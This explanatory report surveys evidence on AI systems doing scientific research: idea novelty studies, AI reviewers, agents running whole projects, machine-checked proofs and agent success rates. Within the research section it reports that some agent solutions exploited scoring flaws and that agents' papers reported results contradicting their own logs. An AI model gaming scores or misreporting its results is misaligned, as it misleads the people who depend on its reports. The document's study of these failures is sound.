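Even if intelligence mattered a great deal to scientific achievement, the correlation between the two could be weak among scientists, because their intelligence scores span a narrower range than the general population's. This effect, called range restriction, undermines the argument some people make that a more intelligent machine would add little to science because the most successful scientists score only a little higher than their colleagues.

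Correcting for range restriction gives an estimate of how ability and success are related in the whole population, including people who never became scientists. The estimate doesn't cover minds more able than any in that population, so it doesn't support the conclusion that much greater intelligence would bring many more discoveries.

Range restriction hides the importance of resources as well. Nearly all the physicists at a leading university have a good library, fast computers and well-informed colleagues, so a study of that university would find that they hardly predict success. Agarwal and Gaule found a large effect when they widened the range of circumstances by comparing contestants from rich and poor countries. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth did the same for ability by giving gifted children a test hard enough to distinguish between them. A study of ordinary working scientists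 would have missed much of both effects, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether an AI research agent needs more intelligence or more equipment.

### Beyond the human range

IQ scores are ranks that psychologists have converted to a bell curve. A score of 160 means that only about one person in 30,000 would do better, not that someone reasons 60% better than average. With about eight billion people alive, the highest score anyone could be expected to reach is around 200, so an IQ of 400 has no meaning.

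Extrapolating beyond the top Olympiad score is similarly unreliable, because a curve that flattens just above the perfect score of 42 would fit the contestants' results as well as one that keeps rising. If each point kept adding 4.5% to citations, a hypothetical score of 142 would predict about 82 times as many citations as a 42. Whether the returns continue depends partly on how far intelligence can substitute for experiments, which economists study with models of research.

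Human data also can't show how much many copies of one person would achieve. Each Olympiad contestant had one career and could work on only a few problems at a time. If 1,000 copies of the best contestant had all become mathematicians, they might have solved many more problems or kept choosing the same ones.

A high test score may also mean something different for a machine. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a child who excels at contest problems will probably also be good at learning new subjects and spotting errors. That is why the score helps predict success in research. But developers can train an AI system heavily on contest problems and improve its score much more than its other skills. Such a system could outscore every teenager at the Olympiad and still be poor at thinking of new questions.

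## How original are the ideas of AI systems?

Contest scores don't show whether an AI system can think of new questions, so researchers have begun to study its ideas directly. They look at novelty, variety and research taste. An idea is novel if nobody has proposed it before, and a set of ideas has variety if its members differ from one another. Research taste is skill in judging which questions, ideas and results are worth pursuing. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, it has novelty without variety if it proposes the same new idea 1,000 times. A system that proposes 1,000 different ideas but can't tell which are good needs someone else to find the few that matter.

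### Ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from AI and human experts. They paid 49 researchers who study how computers process language to write one idea each, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide where they came from, and 79 experts rated them from 1 to 10. For novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and the group on average ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

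A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
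|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those gaps could be due to chance. The AI ideas in the follow-up had initially scored up to half a point above the average AI idea in the first study, so lucky early ratings could explain only part of a fall of nearly two points. On most measures, the experts' scores for a proposal did not predict the scores for the finished work well, so ratings of untested ideas need caution, no matter who gives them.

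### Hypotheses for scientists' own puzzles

The largest study of such ratings, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers many more models and fields. It began with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The researchers avoided the main archive for physics, mathematics and computing because its papers are a standard part of models' training text. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background facts and the paper's hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 language models the puzzle and the facts, but not the paper's hypotheses, and asked each model to propose its own.

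Each participating author received five of these hypotheses for their own paper. They rated each hypothesis on its novelty, its feasibility, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they were to pursue it. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 gave usable answers, which produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which is a prediction that an expected effect doesn't exist (for example, that a drug won't change how long patients live). Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors predicted a null, no model did. Models still predicted nulls less often than humans when they could search the web or read the paper's introduction.

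One likely reason is that journals publish few negative results, so models see few of them in training. Training models to please their users might also contribute, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the authors had preliminary results and laboratory experience that the models lacked. Some authors may also have written their hypotheses after seeing the data. Even so, a system that rarely expects an effect to be absent will be slow to suggest experiments that could rule out a popular theory.

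### Do the ideas differ from one another?

In the 2024 study, the agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates. Under the earlier assumptions about repeated attempts, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would typically be worth 36 times as much as a median idea, compared with 15 times for the best of 200.

Bao and colleagues found the same problem in models that answer immediately, which produced very similar hypotheses for a given paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced a wider range of hypotheses, about as varied as the human authors' own.

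Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that reasoning had the opposite effect. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and AI ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they set out to fill. Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate methods or bodies of research, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Switching on reasoning raised this share from 49.7% to 71.1% in one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in another.

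The two results are compatible. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues looked at the type of idea. Two hypotheses about different proteins can be far apart in meaning and still be the same type of idea. The tasks also differed: Bao and colleagues supplied a puzzle, whereas the models in the other study had to find one. Reasoning may therefore widen the range of answers without widening the range of questions, although a test of two models is weak evidence for this.

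Papers with a few atypical combinations of earlier work are more likely to become hits, so connecting separate work isn't a fault in itself. But these models mostly connected works that a human author had already brought together in one paper. Human authors more often changed something specific. About 9% of their ideas replaced one part of an existing method, compared with under 1% of the ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely.

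Agents that can search the literature also produce a narrow range of ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 ideas from five agent designs with human papers in the same 155 research areas. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. They also stayed closer to the five papers each agent started from than later human papers citing any of those five did. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because a paper can cite another in passing and be about something else. Four of the five models were small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range.

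Variety seems to help when agents can test their ideas. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 100 attempts each at the Autoresearch task, improving the training of a small language model. Almost every attempt differed in some detail from those before it, but far fewer changed a setting, or a combination of settings, that the model hadn't tried before. The share that did ranged from 22% for GPT-5.5 to 48% for Kimi K3. Models with a higher share tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.79), though with six models this falls just short of statistical significance.

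Attempts in new directions made up 37% of the total but brought 63% of the improvement. This is partly because every direction is new at the start of a run, when the easiest improvements are still available. A fairer test would compare new and familiar directions at the same stage of a run, or instruct some agents to explore more widely than others.

### Telling good ideas from bad ones

A wide range of ideas is useful only if someone can choose among them, and scientists have biases of their own. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. They gave probability about two and a half times as much weight as novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, however they rated them. All participants knew that the ideas came from AI, which may explain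 some of this reluctance.

The authors may have had a good reason to prefer familiar ideas, rather than doing so out of vanity. They had already done the research, and if their data supported their own hypothesis, a similar one would rightly seem more likely. But this preference makes authors' willingness to pursue an idea a poor measure of its originality.

Language models did worse as judges. Their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. They rated nearly everything as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. The models also favoured AI ideas. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. If the scientists' ratings were the true value of an idea, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 would typically pick an idea worth 2.4 from 100 attempts,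 compared with the earlier figure of 11.7 for a perfect judge.

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, a model that scores outputs according to human preferences. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated and trained the model to give the preferred one a higher score, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two hypotheses. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the scientist prefers A is 73%. In biology, the trained model picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time, and in the social sciences 64%. The best existing reward model managed 49%, which is no better than chance.

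The trained model also outperformed human reviewers, who agreed 61% of the time on which of two conference papers was better. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers were judging finished papers and came from different fields. A model that agrees with scientists may also still have poor taste, since the scientists rated the ideas before anyone had tested them, and the studies by Si and colleagues suggest that such ratings predict results poorly. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests reward models on 3,056 pairs of ideas, also finds that they could be much better.

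AI systems have made faster progress at choosing experiments once someone has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it reaches the best expert's score in half the computing time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

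These tasks gave quick and reliable feedback. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure how large the drop is. The experts were also better than the AI models at recognising when a small improvement was noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, which the models seldom did.

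Agents find it even harder to choose a research direction when they have no score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had asked them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring.

### New methods in long research tasks

A good score doesn't show whether a system found a new method or made good use of old ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this by testing seven leading models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up programs and improving AI models. Each model had two to 12 hours per task and made three attempts. Li and colleagues took each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort them by type. They then checked by hand every solution it had labelled a novel approach.

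Only three of the 252 solutions qualified as novel. The largest group, with 111 solutions, combined several established techniques, and another 16 exploited flaws in the scoring. The novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0. None came from the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.7. To predict the next frame of a video, for example, Kimi estimated how each part of the picture was moving and then corrected the remaining errors. The components were familiar, but the standard approaches to the task didn't suggest combining them this way.

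The figure of three may be slightly too low, because nobody checked by hand for novel solutions that Claude had misclassified. More importantly, Li and colleagues had no human solutions for comparison. Since the tasks rewarded higher scores, a sensible engineer might also have combined known techniques.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI and human solutions by sorting them into four classes: tuned (a known recipe with new settings), composed (a new combination of known parts), modified (at least one part substantially changed) and invented (at least one part that is new to the literature). None of the 540 AI solutions they labelled was invented, but neither were any of the human solutions. Of the human solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

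This shows that the lack of inventions on such tasks is weak evidence of a limit specific to AI. It doesn't prove that people and AI systems are equally inventive, because there were only about two dozen human solutions. Even if experts invented something 10% of the time, there would be an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in a sample that small.

### Can AI replace the concepts it learned from?

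Some researchers think there is such a limit, and that it affects the largest breakthroughs most. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that training teaches a system to predict data whose variables people have already chosen, which ties the system to those people's concepts. In the mid-1800s, William Farr found that cholera killed more Londoners on low ground. He blamed bad air that he thought collected there, but the low districts were in fact closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted where the next outbreak would be worst, but it could not have discovered a microbe in the water, because nobody had recorded one.

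But Farr was human and made the same mistake, because he lacked the right data. Anyone with only those records would have struggled too. John Snow made the case that contaminated water spread cholera by comparing households that bought water from different companies, and Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch later used microscopes and cultures to study germs.

Another of Djajadikerta's examples is harder to dismiss. A model trained on ten million simulated solar systems learned to predict orbits accurately without forming any representation of gravity. In this case the data were sufficient to find the law of gravity, since Newton had worked it out largely from orbits.

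Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but have no mechanism for abduction (proposing a new explanation). Zahavy's example of abduction is general relativity. Einstein had few observations to generalise from, and he could not deduce his starting assumptions because the rest of the theory followed from them.

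One reply is that human breakthroughs are largely recombinations too. Darwin drew on Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics, and AI systems can combine distant fields in the same way. According to Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Jeannot still considers it unproven that AI can produce a paradigm shift, a change in a field's basic concepts. Mathematicians had already posed the question that the model answered, whereas Darwin changed what biologists meant by a species. Recombination can lead to new concepts but usually doesn't, so the reply shows only that a paradigm shift is possible for AI.

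A second reply is that AI systems no longer learn only from existing work. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It soon played at a superhuman level, with moves that contradicted what experts had taught. Developers now also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the models for correct answers. A system trained this way can find solutions that are not in its training text.

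But chess has a clear winner. In a talk described in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind said that nobody yet knows how to reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end. Rewarding agreement with experiments doesn't always favor the better theory either. Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether that was supposed to carry light, at first explained the known data about as well as Einstein's special relativity, so a reward for fitting those data would not have favored Einstein's theory.

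Simplicity could be part of the reward. The program AI Feynman looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of data, and recovered all 100 test equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. However, people had already found those equations and chosen the variables. Simple theories can also be wrong, like J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a positive sphere dotted with electrons.

Other critics question whether the leap needs physical experience, which language models lack. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that Max Planck's leap to quantum theory didn't involve physical experience. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that in mathematics the leap isn't a single ability. If so, AI could acquire some forms of it before others.

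### What evidence would decide between the two views?

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests models on small problems that require a leap, because the usual answer to each breaks a stated rule and only one other structure fits. Several models gave up the usual answer and found the correct one. This is evidence against the strongest skeptical claim, that models can only repeat familiar patterns. But the researchers supplied the rules, while Einstein had to decide for himself which principles a theory of gravity should satisfy.

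*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions by Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses. These confirmations don't settle how original the system's ideas are, because a prediction can be new and correct while using only concepts the field already has.

A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before a major conceptual change, give it the evidence available at the time, and see whether it proposes the change. The model's developers would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text. Mossel warns in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify that an AI finding is new if outsiders can't search the training data.

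The test would also need many runs and a comparison with human physicists. Lorentz and many others had much the same evidence as Einstein but didn't take the same step. If one physicist in 1,000 would have taken it, a model with the same chance per run would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone would then have to recognise the right proposal among the 3,000 without using hindsight.

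Researchers can also track how scientists use ideas from AI systems. If AI systems can change a field's concepts, some of the terms and definitions they introduce should appear in later papers on other problems. Researchers could measure this without relying on anyone's opinion of the original idea by counting how often later papers reuse the new phrases. This method already identifies Nobel-winning work fairly well.

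In Jaffe and Sherburn's data, no model before GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, substantially changed a known component in more than one in 30 of its solutions. Such changes have since become more common. If their share keeps growing and inventions start to appear, the supposed limit will look more like a temporary stage of development. If scores keep rising but inventions remain absent, Zahavy's argument will look stronger, provided that human experts working on the same tasks do invent something.

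## What happens when AI agents run a whole research project?

An original idea is only the start of a research project. The researcher also has to choose a question, plan a test, run it, interpret the result, revise the plan and report the findings. Most projects repeat the steps from planning a test to revising the plan many times, so an agent working alone must keep judging whether it is making progress.

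An AI agent is much more likely to get a whole research project right if a good verifier checks its work. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without any checking, it will get all 20 steps right in 36% of projects. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the agent can try each one up to three times, its success rate rises above 99%. If the verifier misses half of all errors, the success rate is about 59%, even with unlimited tries. The same agent can therefore do much better in fields where errors are easier to catch.

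### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best verifiers. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a program to check every step. Several major AI results of October and November 2026 came with Lean proofs.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). They included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic refuted independently. AI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.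 What Happens Now?* (2026). In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

To judge how much of the research loop the agents carried out, we need to know who chose the problem, how much people helped and how many attempts failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis are useful to compare because people played such different parts in the work on each.

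### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given a long list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that the time needed always grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic and OpenAI both found algorithms that take at most

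2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c. It shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and no multiplier, it is 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. The result changes what computer scientists believe about hard problems, but it won't make everyday software faster.

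In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. In its statement on how the paper came about, Anthropic doesn't mention who gave the model the problem or how many attempts failed.

At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the successful run's output would cost $700. But if only one run in 1,000 succeeded, the discovery would have cost about $700,000, and someone who gave the model a similar problem once would almost certainly get nothing.

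OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). This looks like another case of simultaneous discovery, and suggests that the problem had come within reach of the strongest models. But the first version of OpenAI's paper was unreadable and a team spent ten days rewriting it, so people did much of the work in the last step of the loop.

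Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but somebody still has to check that it matches the one in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic used other copies of its model to compare the Lean proof with the paper. Both companies' proofs also measured time on a theoretical kind of computer, and on 6 November an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported checks that extend the proofs to a model of an ordinary computer.

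In another release, on 6 October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. These errors were in work OpenAI had chosen to publish, so we cannot tell from them how many attempts it had already discarded.

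### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since he was a student, and supplied much of the research taste. He guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

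The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. But Alpöge's attempt to turn it into ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

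The proof settles the question, but it will lead to less new work until someone extracts its main ideas, as experts have already done for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI seems to see a similar problem with its own results, since it calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

In both cases the question was old, famous and precisely stated, so the models didn't have to work out what was worth asking or what would count as an answer.

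### Six days with an open question

Most research questions are less precise. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. For each test, they took the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, asked an agent to answer it, and had people who had written the paper grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders knew the question well.

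One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data has changed so much that a model's predictions from it may no longer be reliable. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It could also ask several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

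The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the original authors' early approaches.

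The papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1. The graders complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to identify five ways the agents failed.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes research publishable | Drew conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked datasets |
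| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Little backtracking | One rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never tried another, with over 100 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both left more than half of their model credits unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Both exceeded the nine-page limit and cut short the time set aside for exploration |

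These failures reinforced each other. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, with experiments too small to give a reliable answer. They treated the weak results as refutations and moved on to something safer. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent could not find a working detector, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One grader called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

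Small experiments can lead an agent to abandon correct ideas. Suppose a quick test detects the effect of a correct idea only 30% of the time. An agent that tests three such ideas once each and drops any that fail will drop all three 34% of the time. If it used more of its budget to raise the detection rate to 80%, it would drop all three less than 1% of the time.

To find out whether the model or the software around it was to blame, the team repeated the data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex system. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little to test its best one properly. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

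The sample was only two papers, both in machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably don't explain the low scores, because the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. The core team acknowledges that several of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and it published its reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation. The agents had no option to report that they had failed to find an answer, which may have pushed them towards writing up weak negative results.

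The results are also already dated. Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in an early trial without extended reasoning, so better reasoning does help with this kind of work. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited, and OpenAI has since released better models than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reported that the relevant skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The shadow evaluations are good evidence of how agents failed in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of how often the newest agents would fail.

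### Good writing and weak experiments

A larger study found similar problems with experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe ResearchArena, a simple set-up that takes an agent from a broad topic to a finished paper. They tested Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers in total for about $9 each.

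An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average score of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But the gap of only 0.25 points between accepted and rejected papers suggests that the AI reviewer is a poor judge, since human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points. If the AI scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, the AI reviewer would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

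The same tool was the most lenient reviewer in the shadow evaluations. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

Zhang and colleagues then let AI reviewers inspect the code and logs behind each paper, and checked all 117 papers themselves. The average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and none of the papers was good enough for a top conference. Some reported numbers that did not match the agent's own output. Others used only one small dataset and one model, or left out parts of the planned experiment.

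The agents differed greatly in how accurately they reported their results. Reported results did not match the records in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex was careful but mostly wrote small pilot studies. Kimi Code tended to present new methods, and spent about four hours on each paper, compared with 13 for Claude Code.

The team reran some topics on a faster chip and ruled out computing power as the main problem, though low spending might still partly explain why experiments costing a few dollars were too small. The shadow evaluations also suggest that money wasn't the main problem, because those agents had far larger budgets and still ran small experiments. They did better on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no fabricated results in the final papers, partly because the main agent had instructions to check its assistants' work and caught five false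 reports. Deciding whether an experiment is large enough to support a conclusion takes more judgement than checking whether a number matches a log, which has a clear right answer.

### Where a data analysis goes wrong

Kosmos, a system for analysing scientific data, offers a closer look at how agents interpret results. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos then runs for up to 12 hours. Its agents analyse data and read papers, and it records their findings in a shared model that it uses to plan the next round. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

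To measure Kosmos's accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers it had cited. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements.

| Type of statement | Share the experts supported | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
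| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the published percentages and total. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for them could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Even so, Kosmos was probably less reliable at explaining what its findings meant than at producing them. A report's main conclusions are usually interpretations, so the overall figure of 79.4% overstates how reliable its most important claims are.

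One of the runs shows the difference. Kosmos received unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which researchers had cooled to a state that protects the brain from injury. Like the original researchers, it found that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates of the largest changes were almost identical to theirs. Kosmos also argued that the brains were not making these building blocks from scratch. The data could not establish that, because they recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

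Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that it did about six months of their own work in one long run. Mitchener and colleagues estimated 4.1 months by counting the papers it read and the analyses it ran. Both figures measure the amount of work, and a scientist would still need time to find out which interpretations were wrong. People also gave Kosmos its question and data, so it did not have to choose what to study or carry out an experiment.

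Anthropic's September 2026 result in molecular biology came from about 950 agents, and there is a dispute over who discovered it. Credit should depend on who posed the question, who recognised the answer and who did the work that confirmed it, not on how many agents were involved.

### Everyday research tasks at OpenAI

Most agents do smaller pieces of research that someone else has planned. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how long such tasks would take a person and how often the company's own agents finished them without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning to give agents more suitable work,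 rather than from better models.

If agents had the same chance of failing in each hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. A rate of 46% would fall to 21%, well below the actual 35%. So the kind of task seems to matter as well as its length, although researchers may also be more selective about the long tasks they give to agents.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. It is fairly easy to test whether such code works and how fast it is, so being able to check the results is evidently not enough if the work itself is hard.

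People still made most of the larger decisions. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Rundown AI describes interviews for the November study in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. The researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of AI in coming up with ideas.

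### Missing judgement or missing feedback?

Agents can prove famous conjectures but struggle with an open question, and there are two main explanations for this. One is that they lack judgement about what to try, when to stop and what a result means. The other is that they could learn this judgement but have had too little feedback to learn it from. If the first fully explains the problem, better feedback will not help much. If the second is right, agents should improve wherever someone can supply enough reliable assessments of their research.

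The shadow evaluations seem to favour the first explanation, because those agents received plenty of criticism. Their built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised most of the faults that the human experts later found most serious. The agents could have started again with a fresh assistant that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they kept adding caveats instead.

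The feedback was less useful than this makes it sound. The reviewer mixed serious faults with minor ones and usually gave a weak reject to work that deserved a much lower grade. We also can't tell whether it recognised bad research, since it might have rejected anything. Most importantly, receiving criticism during one project is different from having learned over many projects which responses to criticism lead to good papers.

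That kind of learning is expensive without a good verifier. Suppose one research habit always leads to better papers than another, and a reviewer picks the better of two papers 60% of the time, roughly the rate estimated for the AI reviewer in ResearchArena. The reviewer would have to compare about 65 pairs of papers to have a 95% chance of favouring the better habit in most of them. If each of the 130 papers cost $3,000, learning this one lesson would cost $390,000. A proof checker can verify a proof immediately and with near certainty, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts.

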